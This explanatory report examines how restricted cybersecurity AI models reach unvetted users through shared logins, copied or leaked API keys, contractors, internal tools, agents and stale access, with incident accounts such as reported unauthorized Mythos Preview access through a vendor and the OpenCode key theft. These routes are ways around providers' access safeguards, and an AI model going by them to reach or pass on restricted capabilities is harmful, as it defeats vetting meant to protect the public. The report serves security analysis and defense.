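# Credential sharing and unvetted users inside organizations approved for restricted AI models

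## Restricted AI models and the organizations approved to use them

A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer refusals, that its developer offers only to customers it has approved. Most of the restricted models of 2026 are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The provider is the company that grants access, usually the developer. It typically approves an organization, such as a bank, a water utility or a security firm, whose staff, contractors and automated programs then use the model in the organization's name. An unvetted user is a person who uses the model in this way but whom no one has checked or designated.

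Suppose a provider approves a bank's application to use a restricted model. An administrator at the bank creates an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use the model. An engineer pastes the key into a script that scans the bank's code for weaknesses. An analyst at an outside firm hired to test the bank's security needs to run the same scan, so the engineer emails the analyst the script with the key still in it. The provider now receives the analyst's requests with a valid key and bills the bank for them, although it checked only the bank and doesn't know the analyst exists. Even if the analyst is honest, the key may stay on the analyst's laptop long after the job ends.

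### Why providers restrict some models

The skill needed to find a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could use, is as useful for exploiting the flaw as for repairing it. Anthropic's publicly available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering, and Anthropic decided not to release it generally.

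OpenAI faced the same problem in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company delayed its Astra model after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, and a few days later gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an existing model. Axios also reported that blocking everyone led to high refusal rates for many defenders in their ordinary work. Providers therefore keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for customers they have checked.

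A restricted model is often the public model with some of its safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and their scores differ on tasks where Fable's safeguards take effect. In such cases, approval gives an organization a model that refuses less, and anyone who borrows the organization's key gets the same model.

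### Three access programs

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Its launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial group at roughly 50 and added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 in early June, though it may have changed since. Export controls later interrupted access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic restored it for some US organizations after the US government approved. Since October, Glasswing members have been moving into the top tier of Anthropic's other program.

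That other program, the Cyber Verification Program, at first gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, while access to Mythos stayed with Glasswing. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic rebuilt the program in three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 under all three. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and both individuals and organizations can apply. Red Team Access is for organizations only and adds authorized penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the US government together vet each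 member of that tier. The two upper tiers cap the number of users.

OpenAI's access program was first called Trusted Access for Cyber. In June 2026 OpenAI described it as one part of Daybreak, a wider set of security products and partnerships, and it now calls the access program Daybreak too. In August OpenAI split access into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Red also reduces refusals on stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and gives access to specialized ones. Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the newest specialized model, which OpenAI launched on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, needs separate approval. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations.

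The programs have grown quickly, and their operators expect much more growth. In June Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools. A provider can get to know 50 partners, but with thousands of customers and a two-day target for deciding Defense Access applications, it has to rely more on those customers to judge individuals.

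### From the provider to the person at the keyboard

People reach these models in two ways. The first is through a website or an app, where they log in with an account name and proof that the account is theirs, such as a password and a code from a phone. The service then opens a session, a period during which the browser presents a temporary token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every click. Many employers add single sign-on, which lets staff log in through the employer's own identity system. When an employee leaves, the employer can cut off access centrally instead of in each service separately.

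Programs send requests to other software through an application programming interface (API). They attach an API key to each request, and no human needs to be present. An ordinary API key is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who has a copy. Session tokens usually work the same way, so someone with a copied token can enter a session that another person opened.

Large customers divide their accounts into workspaces, each with its own members, keys and permissions. OpenAI's API calls such a subdivision a project. Inside a workspace, a named person's place on the list of those allowed to use the model is a seat. Access passes down from the provider through these layers:

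| Link | Who decides | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Organization account | The provider, on an application from the customer's administrator | The organization's identity, the applicant, and the work they describe |
| Workspace or project | The customer's administrator, who switches restricted access on | Which workspaces have access and how the administrator has set them up |
| Seat or API key | The customer's administrator, who adds members and controls where keys will work | For a seat, a named account; for a key, the organization and project it belongs to |
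| Request | Whoever holds the login, session or key | The credential, the time, the network address, the chosen model and usually the text |

After the provider approves a customer, the customer makes the remaining decisions about access, so approval alone changes nothing for most corporate users. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an owner of the customer's API organization has to enable Daybreak for a particular project, and a project owner cannot. Neither company lets customers turn on access in the default project or workspace. This separation lets a firm keep the software that serves its own customers in one workspace and its internal security work in another.

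Anthropic tells approved customers that they don't need to reapply when more staff need the model, because their administrator can add people up to the tier's limit. In the two upper tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. When an organization has Defense Access through Anthropic's Team subscription plan, every user in the organization gets access, without individual selection.

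A provider learns less about who is making requests from API keys than from individual user accounts. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, an employee who signs in with a ChatGPT account needs a role from the workspace owner and must turn Daybreak on before making a request. With API-key sign-in, according to OpenAI, access depends on the project. The key identifies the project a request belongs to, but several engineers and a few unattended programs may use the same project.

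The bank's engineer could make that mistake today under Daybreak Red with GPT-5.6 Cyber. Access to GPT-6 Cyber is harder to share because, by default, OpenAI accepts API requests for it only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance. The analyst's script would fail from a home connection but would run from inside the bank's network. Anthropic's set-up instructions already require customers to turn off API keys in the two upper tiers, and Defense Access will stop accepting them on December 15, 2026. People can still share logins and sessions.

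How much of a request the provider sees depends on the customer's data retention terms and on how the customer accesses the model. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some customers have an exemption that lets them use the model with zero data retention, which leaves less to examine afterwards. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to models, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, and for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers to the program only if they hold a retention exemption. Even a full record of prompts and answers does not establish who typed the prompts.

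### Theft, sharing, undesignated staff and relaying

Several different events can put a restricted model at the service of someone the provider never checked, and the rules treat them differently.

Theft is taking a key, password or session token without the holder's consent, for instance by copying it from a stolen laptop or a public code repository. The thief breaks the law in most countries. The organization is a victim, but it may also have failed in its own duty, because OpenAI requires Daybreak customers to keep project credentials secure.

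Credential sharing means that the holder voluntarily lets someone else use a login, key or session, usually for convenience, as the bank's engineer did. OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell Daybreak access to third parties, and Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself. But OpenAI expects approved users and services to work with a key from the enabled project, according to its onboarding guide, so two approved engineers who run their scripts on the same project key are using it as intended. It is less clear whether a contractor who works alongside the bank's team every day counts as a third party, and the answer depends on the contract.

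An employee can also be an unvetted user without borrowing someone else's credentials. An administrator might give a whole department access when only six of its members do security work. This breaks a rule under Red Team Access or Specialized Access if the extra people are not on the team named in the application. Daybreak customers must restrict access to approved internal users. Department-wide access breaks no rule on Anthropic's Team plan, because the plan itself gives every user access. A new hire in marketing could be permitted by the provider to use a model with reduced safeguards from the first day, even if no one had considered whether that person should have it.

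In relaying, an approved user keeps the credential but puts another person's request to the model and hands back the answer. Much of this is ordinary work. For example, a security analyst who checks a piece of code for a colleague in another department is doing internal security work, which every tier of Anthropic's program covers. Relaying for customers is more restricted. OpenAI excludes externally offered security services and any feature that passes third-party requests through Daybreak. Anthropic allows a security firm to serve clients with the model only after a separate approval, usually as a managed service in which the firm's own staff run the model and review the finished work before the client receives it.

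*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why Anthropic treats finished work more leniently. In the company's view, the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can prompt the model directly and try to steer it toward harm. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has far less room to do that. The argument is sound for a product with a fixed output, but it is much weaker when an employee types in whatever a friend asks for and sends back the full reply. The friend then gets nearly everything that direct access would give, while the provider sees a request from an approved user on their usual laptop.

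## How access reaches people who were never approved

A restricted model can reach unvetted users by at least six routes, all familiar from other workplace software. In each case, someone at the approved organization decides who gets access or neglects to decide. The provider learns about these users, if at all, from the credentials that later appear in its records.

| Route | What changes hands | Who decides | What the provider sees | What it misses |
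|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team login | A password or an open session | The account holder or the team | One named account | How many people use it, and who typed what |
| Shared API key | A copy of the key, or the use of it | The engineer who installs it | The key, its workspace and the requests | Which person or program sent each request |
| Contractor | A guest account, or a colleague's login | An administrator, or the colleague | An outside email address, or only the colleague's name | Whether anyone checked the contractor |
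| Subsidiary | Membership of the parent's account | The parent's administrator | More accounts, perhaps at a second email domain | Who employs and supervises these people |
| Internal tool or AI agent | The model's answers, without the credential | Whoever builds the tool | The tool's credential and requests | The person who asked |
| Leftover access | A login or key that nobody withdrew | Usually nobody | A valid credential | That its holder has left |

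### Team logins and shared keys

The simplest route is one account that a whole team uses. Song, Faklaris and colleagues (2019), in *Normal and Easy*, asked 288 US workers how they passed on new passwords for the accounts they shared. For 34% of the accounts they told each other aloud, and for 19% they wrote the password on paper or a board. For 14% somebody helped the colleague log in, so the colleague may never have learned the password. Staff can also leave a session open. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes a Swedish case in which hospital employees kept the patient registration system logged on and everyone used it. A login code sent to one person's phone slows a team down, but colleagues can wait for that person to enter it.

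When people share an account, even the organization may be unable to tell afterwards who did what. A retail worker told Song and colleagues that wrong information had appeared in a shared financial account and that the firm couldn't confirm who was responsible.

An API key spreads more easily than a password because a program that holds the key works for anyone who runs it. An engineer might put a key in a script that colleagues copy, or in a build system, which tests and packages code whenever someone changes it. Some firms run an internal gateway, a server that adds the key to requests from many staff. Copies accumulate quickly, even on one machine. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a yearly report from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analyzed files that malware had collected from 6,943 computers. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the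 same machine, and 59% of the machines were build servers.

How a customer creates a key determines what the provider can learn from it. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a personal key acts as the user it belongs to, so if five people share one, all their requests appear under that user's name. A service account key acts as an identity that an administrator sets up for a program, and Anthropic recommends this type for any key that several users share. An older type, the workspace key, belongs only to its workspace and is not tied to any user or service account.

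### Contractors and subsidiaries

A contractor can get in with a colleague's login or a guest account. A guest account gives the provider more information because it carries the contractor's own email address, but it may sit outside the controls the employer applies to its staff. OpenAI's *Setting up single sign-on (SSO) for ChatGPT Business* explains that a workspace owner can allow invitations to people at other email domains. If the employer requires single sign-on, the requirement applies only to the domains in its sign-in policy, so an invited contractor may log in another way. The invitation doesn't show that anyone checked the contractor. If the contractor borrows a colleague's login instead, the provider's only clue may be an unfamiliar network address.

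Consulting firms add another risk because their staff hold credentials for many clients at once. GitGuardian found that developers linked to 13 such firms had leaked 1,834 secrets that it classed as critical or highly sensitive. Developers often do client work in personal code repositories, which the client doesn't control.

Automatic account creation can admit a subsidiary's staff in bulk. Suppose the bank from the earlier example owns a small insurer whose employees use a different email domain. A ChatGPT Business workspace can verify several domains, and if the bank turns on automatic account creation, eligible people at those domains can become members by signing in, without an invitation. Membership alone wouldn't give them Daybreak in Codex, but on Anthropic's Team plan it would give them Defense Access. Anthropic would see new accounts under a second domain, but not that the bank's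 security team has never met the people using them. Whether the contract covers these people is a separate question.

### Tools, agents and leftover access

An internal tool lets people use the model without handling the credential. The bank's engineer might connect the model to the company's chat system so that anyone in a channel can ask it to check a piece of code. Standard security advice leads to a similar arrangement. Anthropic tells developers to keep the key on their own server, because anyone who opens a webpage can read a key in its code. It also tells them to have the server create a new request instead of forwarding the browser's. Anthropic then sees the server's key and network address. The tool can record who asked, but only if somebody builds that feature.

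An AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task in several steps, can let even more people reach the restricted model. If the bank's agent reads support tickets and calls the model whenever it finds a suspicious file, anyone who can file a ticket, including a customer, can trigger a request. In *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a survey report from Okta, which sells login software, 16% of workers surveyed said they shared login credentials and passwords with AI tools. If an agent then logs in as the worker, its requests look like the worker's own.

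Access can also outlast the job that justified it. Anthropic's personal keys stop working when their owner loses access to the organization, but a workspace key keeps working after its creator leaves, until it expires or someone disables it. Unless the organization sets a maximum lifetime for keys, a key's creator can choose no expiry date. If a contractor logs in to a guest account without the employer's single sign-on, closing the contractor's account in the employer's identity system doesn't end the access, so an administrator has to remember to remove the guest account by hand.

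Administrators and teams often forget to remove access when someone leaves, or don't mind if it continues. Of the responses Song and colleagues collected, 42% reported changing the shared password after a departure, and 19% reported doing nothing. Some participants trusted their former colleagues or wanted them to keep using the account, and others said the risk was the company's, not theirs. *4 in 10 workers hack former employer passwords for personal use*, a survey by the website PasswordManager, found that 40% of workers had used a former employer's password after leaving, and 60% said they could log in because nobody had changed it.

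### Why people share

Much credential sharing starts when people are assigned work before they have the access it requires. Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, asked Israeli medical staff why colleagues had given them their logins. Among students, 77% said they had no account of their own although their duties required one, compared with 28% of working staff. Students on clinical rotations can change departments every week, while registration is strict and slow. Among interns, 69% said their own permissions were too narrow for the job, compared with 24% of everyone else. Nurses gave both reasons much less often. The researchers suggest that hospitals can define nurses' duties more precisely than doctors', and so can match permissions to them.

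A security team is probably more like the interns than the nurses. During an attack, it may need a specialist from another department within the hour, while the only administrator who can add a user is asleep. Lending a login is then the fastest way to get the work done. For such emergencies, Hassidim and colleagues propose letting every role take one action with full privileges and notifying a supervisor immediately.

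Slow approval puts contractors in the same position. A testing firm that has to apply for its own access won't want to spend half of a one-week job waiting. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff shared passwords to avoid long waits for authorization.

Participants in the same study gave saving money as a motive for only 18% of shared accounts, compared with 24% for temporary or emergency access and 33% for having fewer logins to manage. Price per seat does drive some sharing, and earlier research found large groups using one login for services that charge by the person. A cap on users might be a stronger temptation to share than a price, because a team that has filled its seats can't buy another. Refusing a colleague is also awkward, since people tend to take a shared password as a sign of trust.

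An automated scan that runs every night can't log in with a code from somebody's phone, so it needs a non-human account. Engineers at Anthropic's customers have to ask an administrator to create one, but they can create a personal key in a minute. An engineer can instead put that personal key in the build system, but the scan will break when the key's owner leaves. Anthropic warns customers about this. A team that depends on such a key has a reason to keep a departed colleague's account open.

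### How common sharing is at work

Of the 299 people who answered a survey by Hassidim and colleagues, 220 (73.6%) said they had at some point received a colleague's credentials. Those who gave a number reported receiving 4.75 sets on average. All 45 residents had borrowed a login, as had 38 of the 66 nurses. The researchers asked about receiving credentials because a question about giving them away might have sounded like an accusation.

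The figure is high but uncertain. About 2,500 people saw the survey, by email or on Facebook, between January 2014 and January 2015, and roughly one in eight answered. People who had borrowed a login may have been more likely to respond. If none of the non-respondents had ever borrowed one, the true share would be about 9%. The question also had no time limit, so someone who borrowed a login once during an internship ten years earlier counts the same as someone who does it daily.

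Surveys of the wider workforce give lower numbers. Song and colleagues cite a 2019 poll in which 34% of 1,507 US adults said they shared passwords or accounts with co-workers, and an older survey of 1,167 people in which 23% sometimes shared passwords within their work group and 7% with colleagues outside it. In the most recent survey, conducted by the security company WatchGuard in April 2026, 30% of 684 employees of small and midsized firms in eight countries said they shared passwords, according to TechInformed's *WatchGuard survey finds password reuse and shadow AI among SMB employees*. WatchGuard didn't publish details of its sampling.

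Sharing beyond the organization would worry a provider more, and it doesn't seem to be rare. In a late 2025 poll of 2,000 employees in the UK and Ireland, the insurance broker Gallagher reported that one in five had shared work logins or passwords with someone outside their organization. In PasswordManager's survey the share was 27%, and 45% of those who had shared said the other person helps them with their work. These figures may include many trivial cases, such as giving a marketing agency the password to the company's social media page.

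Self-reports probably miss some sharing too. In the hospital interviews behind *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most interviewees denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. Sharing may also be concentrated among some of the staff. Lee (2026), in *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers*, sorted 213 employees of a Korean hospital into three groups by how carefully they handled patient information. The least careful group, 16% of the employees, averaged only 3.08 out of 5 on keeping their logins to themselves. However, Lee found the line between the two less careful groups unstable, and the scores can't be converted into a percentage of people who share logins.

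None of these surveys asked about restricted AI models. Participants in *Normal and Easy*, all of whom shared at least one account, shared 11.4 each on average. The most common were Facebook pages and company email, where several people have to use the same identity. Members of a restricted program have more reason to be careful, since many of them work in security and their employer could lose a tool it values. But they also have scarce seats and urgent work, which give them reasons to share. The surveys make it hard to believe that no members share access, but they can't support any particular estimate of how many do.

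Even a very low rate of outsider access would matter in a large program. Suppose, for illustration, that each approved organization has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, independently of the others. With 50 organizations, about the size of Project Glasswing at its launch, the chance of at least one case in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With the 2,000 organizations in Daybreak, at least one case is practically certain, and the expected number of organizations with a case is 20 per year.

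### Shared AI accounts and exposed keys

Providers have seen sharing in their ordinary AI products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported that Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, citing account sharing and the resale of access among its reasons. Anthropic didn't say how many people were sharing, though its statement shows that it could detect some of it. It expected the limits to affect 5% of users, but that group also included people who ran Claude around the clock, so 5% is not an estimate of sharing. Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly price can save money by splitting the cost or make money by selling spare capacity, but a bank's security team has little reason to do either.

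Counts of exposed API keys are far larger but harder to interpret. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in public code in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Part of the rise may come from better detection, because the company added many new detectors for AI services that year. A detected key may also no longer work. When GitGuardian tested 24,008 secrets from files that connect AI models to other tools, 2,117 (8.8%) were live. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) likewise calls the previous year's total a vendor measurement, not a census.

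Academic researchers who tested every key they counted found much smaller numbers. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million popular websites as they were in September 2025. They found 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, of which 181 still worked. Those 181 appeared on 256 sites, or roughly one in 36,000. The researchers call their totals a lower bound because they searched only landing pages and their software misses keys that sites store in encoded form or assemble from fragments. Across all 14 services they checked, exposed credentials had stayed online for 12 months on average. About half disappeared within two weeks after the researchers notified the owners, so many owners had probably not known their credentials were exposed.

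Most of these keys don't give access to a restricted model, because few belong to a project or workspace with restricted access switched on. The counts are better evidence of how engineers treat keys in general. The most worrying figure is that more than 64% of the leaked credentials GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

Unvetted users are more likely to be colleagues who find a key in an internal system than strangers who find one in a public leak. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 came entirely from outside code, in chat, ticketing and documentation tools such as Slack and Jira, where people often paste a key to fix something urgent. Anyone who can read the repository or the channel can copy the key, even if nobody decided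 to share it with them. The provider sees only another request from the approved organization.

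## Recorded cases of access passing to outsiders

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 21, 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing model, on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. The other cases below involve less dangerous models or no AI, but some have clearer records of how long a credential worked and who noticed.

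### The Mythos Preview case

The group met in a private Discord channel where members gathered information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model online. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that the guess drew on information hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

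Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos through the computer systems of one of its vendors. It also said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's systems or affected Anthropic's core systems. It neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used the model. Both assurances could be true even if the group used Mythos every day for two weeks, because getting answers from the model didn't require going beyond the vendor's systems.

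The rest of the story depends on one person, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously for fear of reprisal, and on screenshots and a live demonstration that the group gave Bloomberg's reporters. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but weaker evidence of when its access began or what it had asked the model to do. The group described its motive as curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but its members had an obvious reason to make their conduct sound harmless. A record of their prompts would be better evidence, and Anthropic might have one if it kept this traffic.

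The Next Web and Quiroz-Gutierrez both retell Bloomberg's story, so they don't confirm it independently. Accounts also differ on what the contractor's worker did. In The Next Web's version, the worker appears to have helped the group get in, at least in part. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the worker first used their own access to reach the model and then opened it to colleagues. If so, an insider deliberately shared access, whereas the case was closer to a break-in if the worker supplied only background knowledge.

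The reported gap was at a supplier of Anthropic, and nobody has reported that a bank, software firm or other approved Glasswing customer let the group in. The Next Web also places the weakness between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at the vendor. Stricter vetting of Glasswing applicants would therefore probably not have prevented the leak. Anthropic would have needed tighter limits on what people could reach from the supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, instead pointed to the number of partners, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a large group made a leak nearly inevitable.

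The case still matters for approved organizations, because they hire contractors too. Anthropic chose this supplier and could set conditions for its work. It has less influence over a testing firm that a customer hires, and may not know the firm exists. If a developer can lose control of a model through its own supplier, it can't safely assume that hundreds of customers will do better with theirs.

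Anthropic has not named the vendor or explained how the access ended. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's account of the Bloomberg story, the group still had access when the story appeared. If the access began on April 7, it lasted at least 14 days. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation.

Anthropic has not disclosed whether it had detected the group through its monitoring before Bloomberg's reporters contacted the company. Its statement that it was investigating a report is consistent with having just learned of the problem from a journalist, or with already watching the group and preferring not to say so. If Anthropic missed two weeks of regular use by outsiders when it had so few partners to watch, it would have a harder time detecting such use in a much larger program.

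### Two published keys to xAI's models

In 2025, two people accidentally published API keys that would have let strangers use models made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many of these models were private or unreleased. They were not restricted in the sense used for Mythos, because xAI had not set up a program to offer them to approved customers for security work.

The first key belonged to a member of xAI's technical staff, who left it in a code repository on GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. GitGuardian found that the key opened at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased and development versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025). xAI appeared to have trained some of the other models on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two more of Musk's companies.

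GitGuardian told xAI that anyone who used the key would do so under its owner's identity. A stranger's requests would therefore have appeared in xAI's records as those of an employee allowed to use these models. KrebsOnSecurity described what someone could have done with the key but did not report that anyone had used it.

GitGuardian's software automatically warned the employee about the key on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly. xAI told the firm to file a report through its bug bounty program, which takes reports of security flaws from outsiders. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub. That stopped new visitors from finding the key there, but it did not disable any copies people had already made. KrebsOnSecurity did not report whether or when xAI revoked the key.

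Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys was the first to publicize the leak. GitGuardian's researchers saw his LinkedIn post, looked into the key and then alerted the company. Caturegli blamed the long exposure on weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring. It probably also lasted so long because the first warning went to the person who had made the mistake rather than to the security team, which could have acted on it but apparently heard nothing for two months.

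In the second leak, Marko Elez, a US government employee at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), published a private xAI key on July 13, 2025, according to *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI* (Dissent, 2025), which quotes Krebs's reporting. KrebsOnSecurity reported the leak the next day and counted more than four dozen models that anyone could have used with the key. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* put the number at 52 or more and said that Elez had uploaded the key to GitHub inside a script.

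Those models included the latest version of Grok, whose name ends in 0709. If those digits stand for July 9, xAI had finished that version only four days before the leak. This would suggest that a key can gain access to new models without anyone reissuing it, unless its owner limits it to particular ones. An engineer who publishes an old key may then expose a model newer than the key.

KrebsOnSecurity noted in April that Elez had worked at several of Musk's companies, but that doesn't establish how a government employee came to have this key. It is also slightly unclear who employed the first leaker. Krebs's July story, which Fullerton College reposted, calls that person another DOGE employee, but the May story, which covers that leak in detail, says the person worked at xAI.

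Both keys gave access to far more models than a simple script would normally need. OpenAI and Anthropic require a separate project or workspace for restricted access, which limits this danger unless an engineer publishes a key from that project or workspace.

### Theft from OpenCode's store of keys

In each xAI case, one person exposed one key. In October 2026, an intruder may have obtained the keys of many teams at once from OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the head of the company behind the tool claimed about 13 million monthly users in July.

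OpenCode offers teams an optional hosted service called Console. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key there, and Console attaches the key to each member's requests. Members can use the models without seeing the key, so they can't paste it into a script or email it to a contractor. Console works like the internal gateways that some firms run, except that an outside company holds the keys. This leaves fewer copies on laptops but puts many customers' keys in one place.

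On the night of October 16, an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The next morning, the company emailed affected customers that keys saved in their workspaces might have been exposed. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reported that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users. OpenCode has not said how many users or keys that is. The percentage can't be applied to OpenCode's 13 million users, because Console is optional.

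This was theft from a pooled store, not credential sharing between people. The customers had given Console their keys because its design required it, and a thief could get those keys without the customers' staff doing anything wrong. But the customers had trusted a company that their AI provider may never have checked.

Several customers said they had paid for usage that wasn't theirs. One reported losing $281 through an OpenAI key and $168 through an Anthropic key, and another reported losing $1,700. On Reddit, one user reported $400 of unauthorized use on an Anthropic account, and another reported about €200 of Google usage, followed by the suspension of the project. These are the users' own figures, and people with large losses were probably the most likely to post. OpenCode has said that keys may have been exposed, but has not said that anyone copied or used them. Still, several similar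 complaints appeared within a day or two of the intrusion, so thieves probably used at least some of the keys.

杨 (2026), in *OpenCode 遭攻击*, reported that some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode told them about the breach. Such an alert can reveal a stolen key even when the company that stored it hasn't noticed the theft or doesn't yet know whom to warn.

Customers couldn't solve the problem in Console, because deleting a key there leaves the thief's copy working. Only the provider can revoke the key. A spending limit in Console doesn't help either, because it counts only requests that pass through Console, and a thief can send requests straight to the provider. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic said the company had revoked all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked, according to *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 on October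 18. A provider that knows which keys have leaked can disable every copy without waiting for each customer to read an email.

OpenCode connected the breach to a large-scale distillation attack but did not explain the connection. In such an attack, someone collects huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model. The Hacker News noted that Anthropic had described stolen API keys as one way attackers gain access to its models for this purpose. The customer will probably notice the large bill from so many requests. But a thief who wants a restricted model's help with a single attack might send far fewer, and the charge could easily pass for normal use.

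Nothing in the reported losses indicates that any of the OpenCode keys gave access to a restricted model. But if a customer had saved such a key in Console, it would have been as exposed as the others. An approved organization can create this risk by choosing a convenient tool, even if it never lets an outsider use its account.

In a similar theft in October, intruders breached Railway, a company that hosts software for developers, and stole AI keys that customers had stored there. Railway estimated the unauthorized spending at $740,000, a much larger figure than in the earlier theft, The Hacker News reported in November. This estimate is better evidence of scale than a few posts by OpenCode users, because it comes from the company that lost the keys, which had little reason to exaggerate.

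### A lent credential at the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) documented an older case in which an insider knowingly let a colleague use his access. Bauman (2014), in *Congressional Notification*, told congressional staff about a civilian employee who worked with Edward Snowden, the contractor who later leaked classified documents. The employee admitted to the FBI that he had let Snowden use his digital certificate, a credential that proves a person's identity on a network. He knew that the NSA had denied Snowden access to the information. He also typed his password at Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and according to Bauman, Snowden captured it without his knowledge and used it to gain greater access. Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* notes that Snowden has publicly denied stealing a colleague's password. Bauman wrote that the employee didn't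 know Snowden planned to disclose anything. The employee lost his security clearance and resigned in January 2014.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Credential | Who passed or lost it | How long outsiders had it | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access through a vendor's environment; details not public | Reportedly a worker at a contractor of Anthropic | At least 14 days, by Bloomberg's account | An anonymous source told Bloomberg; whether Anthropic already knew is not public |
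| xAI, spring 2025 | API key | An employee, by accident | At least 59 days of exposure; no reported use | GitGuardian's software, then Caturegli |
| xAI, July 2025 | API key | A DOGE employee, by accident | Exposed from July 13; length of any use unclear | KrebsOnSecurity reported it on July 14 |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | API keys in a pooled store | OpenCode, through an intrusion | Start unknown; Anthropic had revoked suspected Claude keys by October 18 | OpenCode; usage alerts reached some customers earlier |
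| NSA, before June 2013 | Digital certificate and password | A civilian employee, who lent the certificate | Not given in Bauman's memo | The employee admitted it to the FBI |

In none of these cases did an employee of an approved customer give an outsider access to a restricted model. The Mythos case comes closest, but the access there came through the developer's own supplier. The xAI and OpenCode cases show how easily people can lose keys, and the NSA employee's admission shows that someone may lend a credential even in a workplace built around secrecy. Applying these cases to a bank in Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program requires inferring how its staff would behave.

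The keys in the xAI and OpenCode cases were bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has them. Credentials tied to a particular device would probably have protected these models much better. They would have helped less with the NSA employee, who was willing to type his password at somebody else's computer. They might also have helped little in the Mythos case, if a worker with legitimate access chose to let the group in.

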